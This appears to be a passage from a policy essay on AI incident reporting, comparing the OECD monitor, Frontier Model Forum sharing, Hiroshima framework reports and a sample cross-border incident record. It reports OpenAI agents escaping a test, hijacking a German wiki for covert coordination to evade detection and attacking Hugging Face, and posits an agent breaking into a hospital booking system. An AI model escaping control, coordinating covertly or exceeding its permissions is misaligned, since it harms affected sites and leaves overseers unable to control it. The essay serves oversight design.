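The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor already covers many countries without anyone filing a report. Its software collects news articles and groups those that seem to describe the same event. A language model then classifies the event as an incident if AI caused harm, or as a hazard if it only could have. The software also writes a short summary and labels the entry by industry, kind of harm and people affected. Each entry carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

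The monitor has at least three entries on DseWiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the takeover from May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts it in spring 2024. Both dates are wrong, as the agents began posting there in May 2026. Most likely, news stories mentioned "May" or "this spring" without a year and the language model supplied one.

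OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines the wiki takeover and the attack on Hugging Face in one entry. It lists more than 18,000 messages, while the other two entries list more than 15,000 edits. Its explanation calls the wiki "critical online infrastructure", a strange description of a site that had been largely dormant. The label could matter if an official relied on it, because EU law requires developers to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

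A researcher who counted entries would find three incidents, apparently from different years. Duplicates on this scale would also cause many more false alarms in a system designed to detect a sudden rise, as in the earlier Poisson example. A human editor could merge the DseWiki entries and correct the years in a few minutes, so fixing this problem for the most serious cases would take little work.

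The delay is harder to fix. The monitor had nothing to collect until Reuters published its story, 103 days after the agents' first posts. A better language model can shorten the software's processing time but not the wait for press coverage. The monitor could in principle reveal a pattern that no journalist had noticed, for instance if local newspapers in five countries had each covered one odd break-in. But most owners of the sites that OpenAI's agents visited had only a few strange posts, which no newspaper would cover.

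In 2025 the OECD also published a common framework for people who want to file reports themselves. Its 29 criteria, most of them optional, cover the harm, the people affected, the AI system involved and other details. A country can keep its own reporting law and still record incidents in a form that others understand. Wong's pilot could adopt some of these criteria to avoid a long negotiation among its members. But the framework doesn't require anyone to file a report, and there is no office to read the reports.

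### What developers tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the Forum announced that all six companies, none of them Chinese, had signed an agreement to share information about risks.

In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed three things its members share information about: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into a developer's systems; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

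An escaped agent doesn't fit neatly into this list. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, because it demonstrated advanced hacking. Agents that post test answers on a wiki show no dangerous new ability and involve no outside attack on the developer, so a company could reasonably decide it had nothing to share.

As far as public documents show, governments see little of what members share. The Forum's founders wanted to help companies and governments share information, but the slides describe no way for authorities to receive what members tell one another. According to the slides, the Forum also isn't involved in mandatory reporting. Companies may well speak more freely as a result, but a government that finds a flaw in one model can't tell whether the other developers have already heard about it.

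The workshop slides also separate three activities that people often call by the same name:

| | Purpose | Who tells whom | When | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning and prevention | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | Continuously | Explaining to other developers how the agents got out |
| Incident reporting | Oversight | Usually a company tells an authority | Within a set period after the incident | OpenAI's notification of the AI Office |
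| Incident response | Containing the damage and recovering | Everyone affected works together | At once | Shutting the intruder out |

On these definitions, Wong's "incident-reporting pilot" is mostly information sharing, because governments would exchange reports to learn from them. It wouldn't stop an attack in progress. That would take someone on duty with the authority to get an agent switched off.

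The Forum warned the workshop not to design sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. This is sound advice, because if telling a rival about a flaw could start a legal deadline, a company's lawyers would recommend saying nothing. The Forum also warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. That warning is less convincing, because a company can send a short notice first and the analysis later, as OpenAI admitted it should have done after the Medicare breach in Australia.

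*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents and threats second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI companies. For cost-effectiveness, they ranked these systems sixth and plans for responding to incidents third. A government with little money might therefore do better to plan its response to incidents, including whom to call and what to switch off, before it builds a database for sharing them.

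### Public reports under the Hiroshima framework

The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers during Japan's presidency in 2023. It then asked the OECD to create a voluntary framework for organisations to report how they apply the code. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, reports from 25 organisations appeared in 2025, and a second version of the framework followed in late May 2026. Organisations filed 31 reports under the new version between June and September.

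The reports are public and cover seven themes, including one on governance and incident management. The second version combines tick-box answers with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations follow a practice and check what each means by it. It also has a simpler form for small companies and takes account of AI agents. Organisations can file at any time, and the OECD will analyse the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

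These reports describe how an organisation manages risk in general, so they can't serve as warnings. A developer could truthfully describe an excellent procedure for handling loss of control of an agent without mentioning that it had needed the procedure 80 times. Adding a question about how many incidents and near misses the organisation recorded last year, by category, would make the framework much more informative. A high number might partly reflect careful monitoring, so readers would have to compare it with the organisation's description of what it monitors.

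### A sample record for three countries

A shared form has to work for people who know different things about the same event. In the earlier invented case, a Singaporean customer's agent breaks into a Brazilian hospital's booking system. Brazil's cybersecurity agency might send the following record to its counterparts in Singapore and the United States.

| Field | Sample entry | Contested or secret? |
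|---|---|---|
| 1. Record number, version, linked records | BR-2027-014, version 2; linked to SG-2027-003 | No |
| 2. Who reports, and in what role | Brazil's cybersecurity agency, for a hospital that the agent affected | The hospital's name is secret |
| 3. When and where | Began 3 March, 02:10 UTC; hospital noticed 4 March, 11:00 UTC; Brazil | No |
| 4. What happened | An agent used a stolen password and deleted some appointments | No |
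| 5. Harm, actual and possible | Actual: bookings offline for three hours. Possible: patients miss urgent treatment | The possible harm is contested |
| 6. Which model, how sure, and why | Probably Developer X's model, because of text left in the logs; X hasn't confirmed | Contested until X confirms |
| 7. What the agent had permission to do | Customer's account: collect clinics' opening hours | Contested; the full instructions are secret |
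| 8. Technical traces | Server address, account names, hash of the hospital's log | Secret, for investigators only |
| 9. Status and requests | Agent may still be active. Singapore: please identify the customer. United States: please ask X to keep its logs. Reply within 24 hours | No |
| 10. Who may pass it on | Fields 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9: any participating authority. The rest: only with Brazil's consent | No |

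The hospital could supply most of fields 2 to 5 on the first day without knowing which model was involved, or even whether it was dealing with an AI agent. The DseWiki moderator could have done the same in June. Field 8 would have held the usernames, and field 6 might have read "unknown; some names suggest OpenAI". An official who already had a similar record from another site could have connected the two.

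Field 6 requires the reasons because officials can easily start treating a guess as fact as they pass it on. Field 7 will probably cause the most arguments. If the customer told the agent to break in, the case is mainly a police matter, but if the customer asked only for opening hours, the model may have a fault that affects everyone who uses it. The customer and the developer each have an interest in blaming the other, so the record should state who made each claim.

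Participating countries could test the form before relying on it by inventing 20 incidents and writing two reports of each, from different countries' points of view. They could then mix these with unrelated reports and count how many pairs the staff link. If the staff linked 14, the success rate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 85 percent. A test of this size is precise enough to show whether the form works at all, but not to choose between two similar versions.

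### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Who reports | What it covers | Who reads it | How fast | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot (proposed) | Governments, businesses and other users | Serious failures and near misses | Participating countries | Not decided | Countries judge what works and consider a wider system |
| Paris declaration | Companies and governments | Serious cyber and control incidents, and early signs of serious harm | Not decided | "Timely" | Signatories explore a mechanism |
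| US aviation reports | Pilots, controllers and other staff | Unsafe events short of an accident | NASA analysts | Within three working days | Alerts, and anonymised lessons for everyone |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news | Whatever the press covers | The public | After the press | Readers search and count entries |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members | Continuously | Members can fix their own models |
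| Hiroshima framework | Developers and other organisations | How they manage risk | The public | At any time | The OECD compares practices |

The pilot is the only scheme that would let a government read a report from a victim in another country before a journalist has written about the incident, but it also has the most left to decide.

### Objections

Voluntary schemes tend to miss the worst cases, because a company with a serious incident has the most to lose by admitting it. Suppose 100 incidents happen and 10 of them are severe. If developers report half of the minor incidents but only a tenth of the severe ones, the scheme receives 45 minor reports and one severe report. Severe cases then make up 2 percent of the reports but 10 percent of the incidents, so anyone who relies on the reports will underestimate how often incidents are severe. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety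 group, similarly criticizes the Paris declaration for lacking enforcement power.

Taking reports from victims helps because they don't have the developer's reason to stay silent. If victims independently reported 30 percent of severe incidents, authorities would hear of 37 percent of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) instead of 10 percent. Most would still go unreported, so a pilot program can't replace a legal duty on developers to report. Aviation law likewise requires airlines to report accidents, and the voluntary, confidential system collects the smaller events that the law would miss.

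Companies object to reporting the same incident several times. From 2027, a developer could owe reports to the AI Office, California, New York and Illinois, and also be invited to join an international pilot. The obvious solution is one core form that every authority accepts, with each law's extra questions attached. Wong's advice to build on existing efforts supports this, but legislators may have to change their laws first, because California accepts only federal rules as a substitute for its own. Separate accounts from the victim and the developer are still worth keeping, as long as someone links them to avoid counting the event twice.

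Leaks are a more serious worry. NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed a safety report, but it is much easier to keep one of many thousands of pilots anonymous than one of a few frontier developers. Even with the company's name removed, a report about tens of thousands of agents escaping from a hacking test could have come from very few companies.

Circulating less is safer. In the sample record, Brazil could send every participant the five fields that are neither secret nor about the model's identity, and keep the rest in its own files. An official in another country who suspects a connection could then ask whether a particular server address appears in field 8. If the circulated fields leaked, they might embarrass the hospital but would give an attacker little help. The drawback is that someone in Brazil has to answer these questions quickly.

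Finally, the countries where most frontier developers are based may not take part. The United States and China didn't sign in Paris, and a pilot without them would have no official way to get most developers' logs. It could still pool the evidence that victims hold without permission from Washington or Beijing. It could also write to developers directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the declaration and would find it awkward to ignore a record about their own models. The participants could send the same questions to Google, Meta and the Chinese companies, and publish how long each company took to answer.
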